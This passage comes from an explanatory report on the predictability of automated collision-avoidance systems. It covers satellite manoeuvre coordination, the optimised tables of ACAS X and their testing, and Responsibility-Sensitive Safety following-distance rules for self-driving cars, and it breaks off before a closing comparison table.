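Their joint team first considered having a central computer reject any new path that created a dangerous encounter. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues explain that this short rule, though it looked fair, would have put the burden on whoever submitted the next update. An operator could have avoided manoeuvres by updating less often, when safety requires more frequent updates. A more detailed rule book would have needed constant revision, because pairs of operators make their own arrangements and countries have different regulators.

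The team instead built a shared board that lists each dangerous encounter and shows one of three responses. "None" means neither operator has taken a position, "claimed" means one has promised to move, and "refused" means one won't. An operator may refuse because its satellite has no propulsion, because the warning came too late, or because the risk is below its own threshold. The team aimed to check a new path in less than a minute.

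An operator can use a standing rule to work out who ought to move, but not whether the other operator has noticed the encounter. A claim on the board confirms that it has. In the 2019 encounter, ESA would have learned from an entry of "none" that SpaceX had made no plans. But the board can still encourage operators to wait. If one must commit 24 hours ahead and the other only 12, the one with the earlier deadline will usually have to claim the manoeuvre.

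NASA reports that Starling accepted responsibility through this service, then planned and flew a manoeuvre that resolved a close approach with a Starlink satellite. This shows that the exchange works between two real systems, but a single manoeuvre by partners who had designed the service together is weak evidence of how it would perform among many operators, some of them uncooperative.

Borowitz and colleagues, from Georgia Tech and NASA, tested standing right-of-way rules by simulating one year of traffic among 5,824 active satellites, starting in January 2023. Operators received a warning three days before any encounter with a collision probability above 1 in 100,000, and the satellite that had to give way moved one day before the encounter. In some runs the less massive satellite gave way, and in others the more massive one did. Other runs decided by the type of owner or by whether the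 satellite was American. In a tie, the satellite with the lower catalogue number, usually the older one, moved.

In the simulation, making the less massive satellite move took less fuel than making the more massive one move, and it shared the work more evenly among operators. The rule also makes it easier to predict which satellite will move, because mass changes little and both operators can look it up long before the encounter, whereas the collision probability may change with every new measurement. But the simulation left out debris, and the simulated operators all followed the same rule. Small satellites also often have no propulsion, so the rule might make a university responsible for a manoeuvre its satellite can't make.

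### When one manoeuvre leads to another

A satellite that moves away from debris may come closer to another satellite in its own constellation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation*, argue that this can start a chain: the neighbour moves to restore its safe distance, which brings it closer to a third satellite, and so on. Although every satellite follows the same simple threshold, someone who knew the threshold could easily predict only the first manoeuvre.

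A disturbance grows or dies out along the chain depending on how strongly each satellite responds. If each passes on a disturbance 10% larger than the one it received, it is about eight times larger after 22 satellites, whereas if each passes on 10% less, it shrinks to a tenth of its original size. The weaker response stops the chain, but each satellite then recovers less distance than it lost, so the operator has to leave more space between satellites from the start and can fit fewer into the orbit.

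Chen and colleagues looked for such chains in Starlink's tracking data. In June 2023, a NASA satellite approached a Starlink satellite with a collision probability of 1.64 in 100,000, just above the 1 in 100,000 that they give as Starlink's threshold at the time. They trace 22 successive steps from that encounter. They attribute 27 further manoeuvres to a single piece of debris from a Russian weapons test, and report a maximum of 41 for any one external encounter.

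These results depend on the assumption that each satellite responds only to its riskiest encounter. However, according to Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, Starlink's software checks each new path against all the nearby objects in its data and rejects any path that creates another serious risk. A weaker kind of chain is still possible, because those data may be hours old and two neighbours may change their plans at the same time. SpaceX also accepts that a manoeuvre will sometimes create a problem more than 12 hours later that requires another manoeuvre.

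It is also difficult to show that one manoeuvre caused the next. Starlink satellites make small corrections, often daily, to keep their positions, so several neighbours may change orbit one after another for unrelated reasons. Chen and colleagues point out that manoeuvres within the first-generation constellation kept increasing in the second half of 2023, although its size hardly changed. This counts against fleet growth as the explanation, but the increase could also have come from a stricter threshold or from disturbed space weather, which makes predicted positions less stable. SpaceX's records of why each satellite moved would be much stronger evidence.

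The latest figures don't clearly show the predicted damage either. Chen and colleagues warn that chains will use up the satellites' fuel, which they estimate is enough for about 350 manoeuvres each. SpaceX now reports an average of 36 manoeuvres a year for each first-generation satellite and 46 for each second-generation one. If those figures include manoeuvres between Starlink satellites, the fuel would last between seven and ten years.

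Chen and colleagues propose that each satellite take account of the neighbours on both sides when it moves, as well as the object it is avoiding. In their emulation using real operating data, this made Starlink's network last eight times longer without reducing its capacity. It would probably make each satellite's response harder to predict from the threshold alone, because the same encounter could lead to different manoeuvres depending on where the neighbours were.

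## What changes when optimisation replaces hand-written rules?

A satellite operator who uses the common threshold compares one calculated risk with one fixed number. ACAS X, the family of systems meant to succeed TCAS, compares how likely a collision is if it gives no instruction with how likely one is after each available instruction. The designers specified which outcomes are bad, how bad they are, and how aircraft and pilots tend to behave. A computer then worked out the best advisory for every situation in advance, so nobody chose the times and distances at which the system acts.

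ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, chooses from the same vertical advisories as TCAS. Crews hear the same words from either system, although the two systems' logic has little in common.

### How the computer fills the table

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action can lead to several next situations, each with a known probability.

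The situation at one moment is called a state. For vertical advisories, it consists of the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the previous advisory, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. This version of the system can't command turns, so the designers reduced all the horizontal motion to that one time value. This keeps the number of states manageable, though there may still be as many as 10 million. In each state, the possible actions are the advisories and "no advisory".

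TCAS projects both aircraft in straight lines. In the ACAS X model, the other aircraft speeds up or slows down vertically at random, with small changes more likely than large ones. The pilot's delay is also random. According to Katz and colleagues, it follows a geometric distribution, so a pilot who hasn't yet responded has the same chance of starting in each new second. If that chance were one in five, the average delay would be five seconds, but about one pilot in ten would take longer than ten. Judging by crew responses recorded on radar, this is more realistic than assuming that a pilot always starts after exactly five seconds.

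The designers also assign a very large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They assign small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

The computer starts at the end of the encounter, where the costs are obvious, and works backwards. At closest approach, a collision has a cost of 1 and any other outcome has a cost of 0. For each state one second earlier, the computer takes each action, averages the costs of the states that action could lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the cost of the action itself. It keeps the lowest total as the cost of that state, then moves back another second and repeats the calculation.

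Suppose an alert carries a penalty of 0.01. If the system stays silent in a given state, the next state has a 90% chance of a 0.01 penalty and a 10% chance of a 0.11 penalty, for an average of 0.02. If it alerts, the penalties are 0.004 and 0.014 with the same probabilities, for an average of 0.005. Adding the penalty for the alert gives 0.015. This is lower than 0.02, so the system should alert, and the computer uses 0.015 for this state when it evaluates the states one second earlier.

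If we ignore the cost of any later alerts, these averages are simply collision risks, and we can compare three cases:

| Risk if silent | Risk after an alert | Cost of silence | Cost of alerting | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.015 | Alert |
| 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.014 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.505 | Stay silent |

The system's decision depends on how much risk an alert would remove. No threshold on the risk itself gives all three decisions, because the system alerts at a risk of 0.02 and stays silent at 0.5. With these penalties, it alerts if 100 such alerts would prevent more than one collision. This criterion is explicit and short, but a pilot can't see any of the quantities in it.

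According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, an encounter has more possible paths than the universe has particles. Working backwards avoids listing every path. The whole calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer of the time and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

### Waiting when level, and silence when it is too late

Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted the best action in a much simplified version of the model, with time to collision on one axis and height difference on the other. When both aircraft are level, the plot has a large "climb" region above the other aircraft's height and a large "descend" region below it. A notch between these regions shows where the best action is to wait, even though the aircraft are at nearly the same height.

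The system waits because it isn't yet clear which way to send the aircraft. Suppose the risk is 0.03 if it waits and 0.025 if it picks a direction now. The improvement is smaller than the penalty for an alert, so it waits. A few seconds later, one aircraft may have drifted above the other, and the system can choose a direction that it is less likely to have to reverse. The estimate for waiting already includes this possibility, because it is calculated using the best available action from the next second onwards.

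A pilot who knew TCAS would instead expect an alert as soon as two aircraft at the same height met the time test, because they clearly meet the altitude test already. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. They presumably understood the system's purpose as well as anyone, so knowing what an optimiser is meant to achieve doesn't seem to be enough to predict what it will do.

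The other unexpected region is where less than five seconds remain. The simplified system issues no advisory there because its pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, so no instruction could help (the third case in the table). The real logic allows for some pilots who respond faster, so it keeps alerting later than the plot shows.

Silence therefore has more possible meanings than it did with TCAS. The crew can't tell from silence alone whether the system has found no danger, is delaying an alert until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher, or has found nothing useful to advise.

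### What the system adds in flight

The table gives each advisory a value for every exact state, but the system's sensors only estimate the state. TCAS uses the single best estimate. ACAS X uses a set of possible states, each with a probability, and averages each advisory's values across them, weighted by probability.

In an invented example, the intruder is either 100 feet above or 100 feet below. The stored penalties are 0.02 for moving away from it, 0.30 for moving towards it and 0.05 for waiting.

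| Probability that the intruder is above | Descend | Climb | Wait | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.132 | 0.188 | 0.05 | Wait |
| 95% | 0.034 | 0.286 | 0.05 | Descend |

The best guess is "above" in both rows, and the traffic display could look identical. To predict which row applied, a pilot would need to know what the system had detected and what probability it had assigned to that guess.

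The system then adds further costs that the designers couldn't easily build into the table. For instance, these discourage descents near the ground and manoeuvres that don't suit a particular type of aircraft. When another aircraft sends "do not climb", the system adds a large cost to every upward advisory, which in practice rules them out. Several of the exceptions in TCAS therefore remain in ACAS X as extra costs that a person can still read.

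With several intruders, the system looks up the costs of each advisory against each intruder separately. It then takes each advisory's highest cost and picks the advisory for which that cost is lowest. TCAS instead finds an advisory for each intruder and uses rules to combine the advisories.

### How much better is it?

In the 2012 simulations, ACAS X nearly halved the risk of a near mid-air collision compared with TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. It did worse on approaches to parallel runways, where it issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of more than a third. The designers hadn't modelled these approaches explicitly because they are seldom dangerous.

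Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give results for a later development version, 0.10.3, from simulations at Lincoln Laboratory:

| Measure | TCAS 7.1 | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near collisions per 100,000 encounters, US traffic model | 21.8 | 17.4 | 20% |
| The same, in a larger set of encounters | 43.6 | 36.3 | 17% |
| The same, in encounters like Überlingen | 4,106 | 1,873 | 54% |
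| Alerts | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Corrective alerts between level aircraft 500 feet apart | 14,912 | 9,919 | 33% |
| Encounters in which the aircraft crossed altitudes | 3,196 | 1,582 | 51% |
| Reversals | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

The biggest safety gain is in encounters like Überlingen. TCAS assumes the pilot will comply, whereas the model behind ACAS X allows for a pilot who responds slowly or not at all.

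The laboratory that produced these results also helped to design the system. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) is a more independent check. It used simulated European encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours, and real encounters from 12 million hours of radar data. It measured safety by the risk ratio, the share of near mid-air collisions that would still happen with the system installed. The ratio was 4.9% for TCAS and 4.2% for ACAS Xa, or 3.7% for ACAS Xa if the other aircraft broadcast its satellite-derived position. In encounters where both aircraft had a system but one pilot ignored it, the ratio fell from 3.9% with TCAS to 2.1% with ACAS Xa. In the radar encounters, advisories fell from 1,624 to 638.

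Exceptions included encounters between 5,000 and 13,500 feet in which both aircraft had a system and both pilots complied. There the risk ratio rose from 0.36% to 0.46%. EUROCONTROL traces this to vertical chases, in which both aircraft climb or descend together. It calculates that the benefit when one pilot ignores an advisory outweighs this loss if more than 1 pilot in 18 (5.6%) does so. In the radar study of compliance, about 7% of crews had either made no measurable change after 12 seconds or moved the wrong way. This seems to favour ACAS Xa, but only slightly unless weak responses also count as ignoring an advisory.

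Another exception is that crews can rely less on ACAS Xa than on TCAS to issue an advisory when another aircraft gets very close. TCAS issued one in 97% of these encounters. ACAS Xa did so in 85%, so it gave no advisory in about one in seven. The advisories it left out were all for encounters in which the aircraft converged very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety from leaving them out.

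### Approval and use

RTCA, the American standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. In 2022, EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa for European operations. EASA then worked with the FAA on rules, adopted in 2025, that let European aeroplanes carry either TCAS or ACAS Xa. FlightGlobal reports that airlines won't have to install ACAS Xa, and Katz and colleagues expect TCAS to remain in use well after ACAS Xa is introduced.

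In 2026, ACAS Xa is an approved alternative to TCAS II, and crews have to expect both systems to be in use for years. The two systems coordinate using the same messages, so an aircraft with one can safely meet an aircraft with the other. EUROCONTROL's traffic model suggests that encounters between two equipped aircraft will produce more crossing advisories during the transition than they do now, although the number should fall once every aircraft has ACAS Xa. Some pilots are reluctant to follow crossing advisories.

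### What can a person still read?

A person can read much of ACAS X. The standard contains its code, the objectives are explicit, and the table is the same for every manufacturer. With TCAS, each manufacturer has to turn a complicated set of rules into its own software and can make mistakes in doing so.

But nobody reads the table itself. If each number takes four bytes, a 300-megabyte table holds 75 million numbers. Reading one every second, without sleeping, would take more than two years, and the reader would then have to remember how neighbouring entries compared.

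Engineers chose the costs partly by tuning them until the system behaved acceptably. Experts looked at simulated results and asked for changes, such as fewer reversals, and the engineers adjusted the logic and ran the simulations again. Katz and colleagues describe 15 months of this tuning. The cost of a reversal is therefore not simply a measure of how bad the designers think reversals are, and a reader can't infer the system's behaviour from the costs without repeating the calculation.

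Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) explained in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that one attraction of optimisation was easier repair. Engineers can change a cost or an assumption, recompute the table and upload it to the aircraft without changing the code. But a new cost can alter any entry, so they have to test the whole table again, much as they would after editing a rule in TCAS.

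Kochenderfer and colleagues propose separate tables for special operations such as parallel approaches. An aircraft could use one table for the aircraft approaching the parallel runway and the normal table for all others. This would probably reduce nuisance alerts, but the crew would have to know which table applied to which aircraft before they could predict the system's behaviour.

### Searching for failures

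Since nobody can inspect the table directly, engineers test what it does. Ordinary simulation draws encounters at random and counts the failures. This gives good averages, but near mid-air collisions are so rare that finding a particular weakness may take an enormous number of runs.

Lee and colleagues therefore searched for failures deliberately. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the random choices in a simulated encounter, such as when a pilot turns or changes vertical speed. The program gains points if the aircraft nearly collide and loses points for unlikely events, so it searches for the most probable way to make the system fail. The method requires no information about the logic under test.

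The search covered 100 encounters between two aircraft, using an early prototype, and found a near mid-air collision in 18. The program was designed to find such failures, and most of those it found were extremely unlikely, so this isn't a failure rate. In one case, two aircraft crossed altitudes during the five seconds before the pilots responded. One pilot then began the climb that the system had advised, but was now below the other aircraft instead of above it. The system reversed the advisory too late.

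With three aircraft, the search found 25 failures in 100 encounters. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so an aircraft can receive "do not climb" from one neighbour and "do not descend" from another. Normally it stays level and the others go around it. In some of the failures, however, all three aircraft received contradictory messages, held the same vertical rate and collided. The developers already knew about this problem, which also affects TCAS.

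The researchers also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't, and found 28 among the 27,000 paths they kept from 2,700 starting positions. In one, both aircraft were moving towards each other's altitude at more than 4,200 feet a minute. ACAS X instructed both to level off, but they were moving too fast to stop in time and crossed altitudes. It then strengthened the same instructions, which brought them back together. TCAS issued no advisory, and the aircraft passed safely.

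Lee and colleagues attribute failures of this kind partly to the late alerts that make ACAS X less of a nuisance. When they searched instead for encounters in which only TCAS failed, they found 39, from a wider range of starting positions. In one, TCAS issued its advisories just as the aircraft were crossing, then reversed them, and delays in responding made the aircraft cross twice more.

A search like this keeps looking for a plan that fails. People did this badly in the capture-the-flag experiment, where they tended to stop once they had found a plan that worked. But a failure may still exist even if the search finds none, and these searches assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always eventually complied.

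### Proving where an advisory is safe

A proof can cover every case at once, but it requires a simpler model. One approach is to work out the situations in which following each advisory is certain to be safe, and then check the table against them.

A simplified example uses a level intruder and a pilot who takes five seconds to respond and then climbs at 25 feet a second. Let h be the aircraft's height above the intruder in feet (negative if it is below) and t the time to closest approach in seconds. A climb leaves at least 100 feet if

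h + 25 × (t − 5) ≥ 100

With 15 seconds left, the climb is safe from any height down to 150 feet below the intruder. If an entry in the table advised a climb from 200 feet below, the aircraft would end up only 50 feet above the intruder, whereas a descent would have left it 450 feet below. This counterexample would tell the engineers exactly which entry to examine.

The inequality is short enough to read, unlike the table. From the inequality, a pilot can learn what an advisory guarantees, provided the assumptions hold, but can't predict which advisory will come, since both a climb and a descent may be safe in the same situation. In this example, the assumptions fail as soon as the intruder changes height.

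Lee and colleagues explain that exhaustive proof methods are hard to apply to large systems, so researchers often prove properties of simplified models or parts of a system. A proof about a simplified model can miss a failure that the full system has, and a counterexample found in the model may be something the full system would never do.

Neural networks have made such proofs more pressing. To save memory, researchers have trained networks to approximate the cost that the ACAS X table assigns to each advisory in a given state. A network can't match every entry exactly, and where two advisories have nearly equal costs, a small error can change which one the system picks. People can look up the table's entries one at a time but can't interpret the network's parameters individually.

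Verification specialists used these compressed tables as some of their first test cases. One property they can check, according to Katz and colleagues, is that the network always recommends an upward advisory when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. This is as readable as any rule in TCAS, and a pilot could learn it quickly. But no one wrote it into the network, and engineers checked only afterwards that the network follows it.

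A collection of proven properties seems the most promising substitute for readable logic for operators. It could work like the simplified models that Degani and Heymann studied, leaving out most of the machine's detail but never contradicting its behaviour. It would have gaps, probably where prediction is hardest, such as near equal altitude. Someone would also have to choose the properties with pilots in mind, because a property that reassures a certifier doesn't necessarily help a crew.

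### What pilots have tested

Pilots helped develop ACAS Xa. Katz and colleagues describe two flight-test campaigns, with 279 scripted encounters in total, that produced feedback on the alerts. Airline pilots later flew with the system across the United States for nine months, and their experience led to changes in the traffic advisories. The main purpose of that trial was to establish whether the alerts were acceptable, not whether pilots could predict them.

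ACAS Xa might still be easier for crews to work with. In an example from Kochenderfer and colleagues, two aircraft intend to level off 500 feet apart. TCAS issues one of them an advisory to descend through the other's altitude, reverses it to a climb two seconds later, and then issues an advisory to level off. ACAS X waits longer and issues a single advisory, "Do not descend". The crew probably had no intention of descending, so the advisory fits their own plan and they don't need to know the table to find it unsurprising.

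Fewer reversals should help too, since Kochenderfer and colleagues expect unexplained ones to confuse pilots or make them mistrust the system. In the figures from Lee and colleagues, ACAS Xa had 46% fewer reversals than TCAS but also 52% fewer alerts, so the reversal rate rose slightly, from about 4.1 to 4.6 per 1,000 alerts. A pilot will have fewer reversals over a career, but an advisory is no less likely to reverse once it has begun. This is probably because ACAS Xa removes mostly the easy, unnecessary alerts and leaves the difficult encounters.

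EUROCONTROL's results are less favourable for encounters in which only one aircraft has a system. In its traffic model, ACAS Xa reduced reversals by 82% when both aircraft had a system but increased them by 37% when only one did, and the radar data show the same pattern. Advisories against unequipped aircraft became about 41% less common in the model, so each was more than twice as likely to end in a reversal. Strengthened advisories fell by 73% overall, much more than advisories in general. ACAS Xa's first instruction is therefore more likely to be strong enough, but against an unequipped aircraft it is also more likely to be in the wrong direction.

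If ACAS Xa removes 60% of advisories, a European pilot who now gets one about every eight years would get one about every 20. Pilots could then be even more confident that they won't get an advisory on a given day, and they may take the few they do get more seriously, as the fighter pilots did with a system that almost never interrupted them. But they would have even less experience of the system in action and would depend even more on training.

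EUROCONTROL recommends that this training warn crews that some very close encounters will not produce a resolution advisory, and that a timely traffic advisory will not always come before one. In the radar data, ACAS Xa failed to give a traffic advisory at least five seconds before a resolution advisory in 104 encounters with unequipped aircraft, compared with 71 for TCAS. Both warnings are plain-language descriptions of results from running the table through millions of encounters, and a crew can learn them without knowing how the table works.

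## Can fixed limits around an adaptive planner keep it predictable?

Engineers can build a readable property into a system as a limit, rather than checking a finished neural network for it. The planner, which may be learned or optimised, chooses freely unless its choice would break the limit, in which case a written rule takes over. The ground-avoidance system on F-16s applies this kind of limit to a human pilot. Designers of self-driving cars hope to apply it to software, so that the planner can adapt while everyone else has a short rule to rely on.

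Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a prominent example for cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their planner uses machine learning to score up to 10,000 possible paths and picks the best one, but RSS works the same way around any planner.

One reason for a fixed limit is that road testing alone can't establish that a planner is safe. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. Showing by test driving that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to be repeated after any change to the planner's code. A proof about the limit still holds after such changes, and other drivers' expectations could too, if they are about the limit.

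### How far behind is far enough?

RSS formalises five common-sense rules, and the first is not to hit the car in front. Suppose that car suddenly brakes as hard as the designers consider reasonable. The rear car needs time to respond, and might even be accelerating when the braking starts. It then brakes at a rate the designers are sure it can manage. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops in time:

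d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_rear) − v_f² / (2·b_front)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum possible acceleration during that time. b_rear is the weakest braking the rear car will then apply, and b_front is the hardest braking expected from the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The fourth is the front car's braking distance, which the rear car can also use. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

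For example, if two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres. If the rear car takes 1 second to respond and accelerates at its maximum of 2 m/s² during that time, it covers 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s before braking. Braking at 4 m/s², it then needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The minimum following distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

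If the gap becomes shorter than this, RSS prescribes a response. For the first second the car may do anything except accelerate harder than 2 m/s². It must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and a stopped car must not start until the gap is safe. The proof that this works is by induction. Whenever a gap becomes unsafe, it was safe a moment before, so there is still just enough room for the prescribed response. That response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary car, so the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

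When several cars are nearby, the system calculates the highest acceleration each one allows and applies the lowest of these values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to choose their rules carefully for this to work, because if a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate and brake at once.

### Choosing the assumptions

The formula is as explicit as anything in TCAS, but someone has to supply its input values. Each row below changes one assumption in the worked example.

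| Assumption | Minimum distance at 20 m/s |
| --- | --- |
| As above | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| Response takes 2 seconds | 91.0 m |
| Rear car doesn't accelerate while responding | 45.0 m |
| Front car brakes at 12 m/s² | 64.8 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 81.5 m |
| Rear car is on ice and brakes at 2 m/s² | 117.0 m |

The choice affects traffic as well as safety. If every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum distance, a lane would carry about 1,170 cars an hour with a gap of 56.5 metres and about 1,740 with a gap of 36.3 metres. In the rule, the rear car's braking rate sets both the minimum distance and how hard the car must brake when it reaches that limit. Choosing 6 m/s² therefore shortens the gap but requires harder braking.

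Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because the values define what drivers may assume about one another. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calls them a culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness. If the rule assumed that any car ahead could brake as hard as a race car, an automated car would always leave the gap needed to follow one safely.

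Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for a software library that implements RSS, compares minimum distances at 50 km/h with a two-second response time. The minimum is about 40 metres if the rear car never accelerates while responding, and about 80 if it might accelerate at 4 m/s². German drivers customarily leave 25 metres. Intel decided against allowing the shorter distance when a car isn't planning to accelerate, because a car can gain speed unintentionally, for instance downhill, and because a legal minimum would apply whatever the car planned to do. This makes the limit simpler, but the car must sometimes leave room for an acceleration that its planner has already ruled out. Similarly, TCAS can alert a crew that is about to level off anyway.

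Sideways movement is harder still, because two cars side by side must each have room to drift during the response time and then correct without touching. A 2-metre car centred in a 3-metre lane has half a metre on each side. To fit a two-second response into that space, Intel suggests assuming that drivers move gently, accelerating sideways at no more than 0.2 m/s² and correcting at 0.8 m/s². *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses 1.5 m/s² for both. With Intel's two-second response, those figures would require 6 metres on each side, the width of two lanes. The paper instead assumes a quicker response of 0.6 seconds, which reduces the space needed to 0.54 metres.

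The same paper also chose its braking rate so that RSS would roughly match a rule German drivers already know, *halber Tacho*: leave half as many metres as the speedometer shows in kilometres per hour. With the paper's values and both cars at the same speed, the formula gives these distances:

| Speed | Half the speedometer | RSS minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 km/h | 25 m | 21 m |
| 100 km/h | 50 m | 48 m |
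| 130 km/h | 65 m | 69 m |

A driver could predict the limit quite well from the familiar "half the speedometer" rule without seeing the formula. But the rule gives too short a distance when the car in front is slower. At 100 km/h behind a car doing 50 km/h, the formula requires 84 metres, while the rule still gives 50. A driver relying on the rule would think their car was braking much too early for slow traffic.

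No single set of values works for all road conditions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that a following distance suited to an icy hill would be so long on a dry, flat road that nobody would want the car. Cars can also become unsafe while obeying the rule. In the worked example, a rear car following at the minimum distance of 56.5 metres suddenly needs 117 metres when it drives onto ice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for wet roads, ice and snow, so a regulator could publish a table of values for each condition. The rule would still be explicit, but nearby drivers would have to guess which values the car was using.

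Human drivers are no more uniform. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared about 14 million data points recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo with a safe-distance traffic rule other than RSS. Just over half of drivers followed the rule strictly, and most of the others broke it only slightly. A car that always keeps its full distance is therefore fairly ordinary, although other drivers will probably move into the gap more often than its designers want.

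### What standards and regulators prescribe

The engineering body IEEE published a standard on these assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. According to an overview by IEEE (2022), the standard lists what designers must make assumptions about in each kind of situation. When one vehicle follows another, for example, they must assume a maximum braking rate for the vehicle in front. The standard gives this rate as a symbol and leaves the designer to choose the number. It also sets no pass or fail criteria.

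The working group's reasons are clear from the pedestrian speeds it collected. Maximum values ranged from 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for people running across an intersection, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. A car that allowed for the higher figure everywhere would have to drive very slowly past every pavement. A companion document from 2024 gives guidance on finding suitable values, according to the group's page, IEEE's *WG*. The standard does not cover errors in what the car's sensors detect.

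So two manufacturers can both follow IEEE 2846 and keep different distances. A reader of the standard learns which questions the manufacturers had to answer, but needs their answers to predict how either car will behave.

Some regulations contain numbers. The IEEE overview cites a German rule that lets an automated car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². It also cites UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. Under that definition, an RSS car set to brake at 6 m/s² would perform an emergency manoeuvre whenever it braked at that rate, while one set to 4 m/s² might not.

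Regulation 157 also has a formula for cut-ins, where a slower car moves into the lane ahead. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, explain that the automated car must avoid a collision if

time to collision > speed difference / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

at about the moment when the other car reaches the lane marking, provided its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or about 12 metres. This is a readable criterion for the result. It tells a lawyer which collisions the car should have avoided, but the manufacturer decides whether the car avoids them by braking early and gently or late and hard.

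In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted a much broader regulation. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the manufacturer must present. It covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs. UN News (2026) reports that automated driving must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. That benchmark is more like the "ordinary practice of seamen" than a distance in metres. A cyclist can't use it to work out when a particular car will brake, although an approval authority can weigh evidence about whether the car meets it.

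Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that these systems cannot rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time. This provision should help predictability more directly, because a planner may have learned its behaviour in the factory but shouldn't keep learning on the road. People who have watched such a car can therefore expect what they learned to hold at least until the next software update.

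### What the car will not do

If its assumptions hold, RSS lets operators predict that the car won't run into the one in front, but almost nothing else about what it will do. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes RSS in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and leaves the car's choice open wherever the rules allow more than one action. It proves that no permitted choice leads to a collision with the car in front. The proof includes no information about how the planner chooses among permitted actions, so it applies to any planner that follows the rules.

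At a gap of 100 metres in the worked example, the planner may accelerate, hold its speed, slow down or change lanes, and a passenger who knows the formula can't tell which it will do. Nor can the passenger assume that the gap will never fall below 56.5 metres, because another car may cut in at 30. RSS prescribes a response when the gap is too short but doesn't guarantee a minimum gap.

A person might still predict when the limit will override the planner, but only if they know the car's settings. Suppose an automated car is doing 20 m/s and closing on a car doing 15. If its braking rate is set to 4 m/s², it reaches the limit at 67 metres. If the rate is set to 6 m/s², it reaches the limit at 47 metres, four seconds later. A driver following behind can't see which setting the car uses. Someone supervising the car could see the gap and the limit on a display, and would then know how close the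 override was.

Mattas and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, used drone recordings of German motorways to compare RSS with three other models, including the two in Regulation 157. In 99 severe cut-ins, RSS avoided every collision, as the human drivers had. The regulation's formula wrongly classed 14 of the cut-ins as unavoidable collisions, and its model of a careful driver wrongly classed 9. In those cases the human drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s², apparently because they had seen the cut-in coming and slowed down early.

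Mattas and colleagues then ran the models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles in adjacent lanes, where nobody changed lane and no braking was necessary. RSS braked in 786 cases (0.3%), but it braked hard. They think this would probably surprise the surrounding traffic, because a human driver would rarely do it. They attribute this to the rule's all-or-nothing form and expect other parameter values to change how hard the car brakes but not the overall pattern.

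This is a fair criticism of RSS used alone. But the simulated car kept a constant speed until a model triggered braking, so no planner was operating within the RSS limits. A good planner would normally slow down gently well before the limit, and other drivers would seldom see the override. They would then have to predict the planner's behavior, and knowing the limit would help them very little. Mattas and colleagues also inferred surprise from the braking, without asking any drivers what they expected.

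In a few simulated cut-ins, RSS caused a collision by making the automated car brake. The car was much faster than the one drifting slowly into its lane, and would have passed it before their paths crossed if it had kept a constant speed. A limit of this kind can't be safe in every case, and someone who thought it made the car brake only when braking helps would be wrong here.

The researchers' own proposal, the Fuzzy Safety Model, also has fixed and published formulas, but it replaces the single threshold with a gradual response. With both cars in the same lane at 20 m/s, and the values used in the paper, the two rules behave like this:

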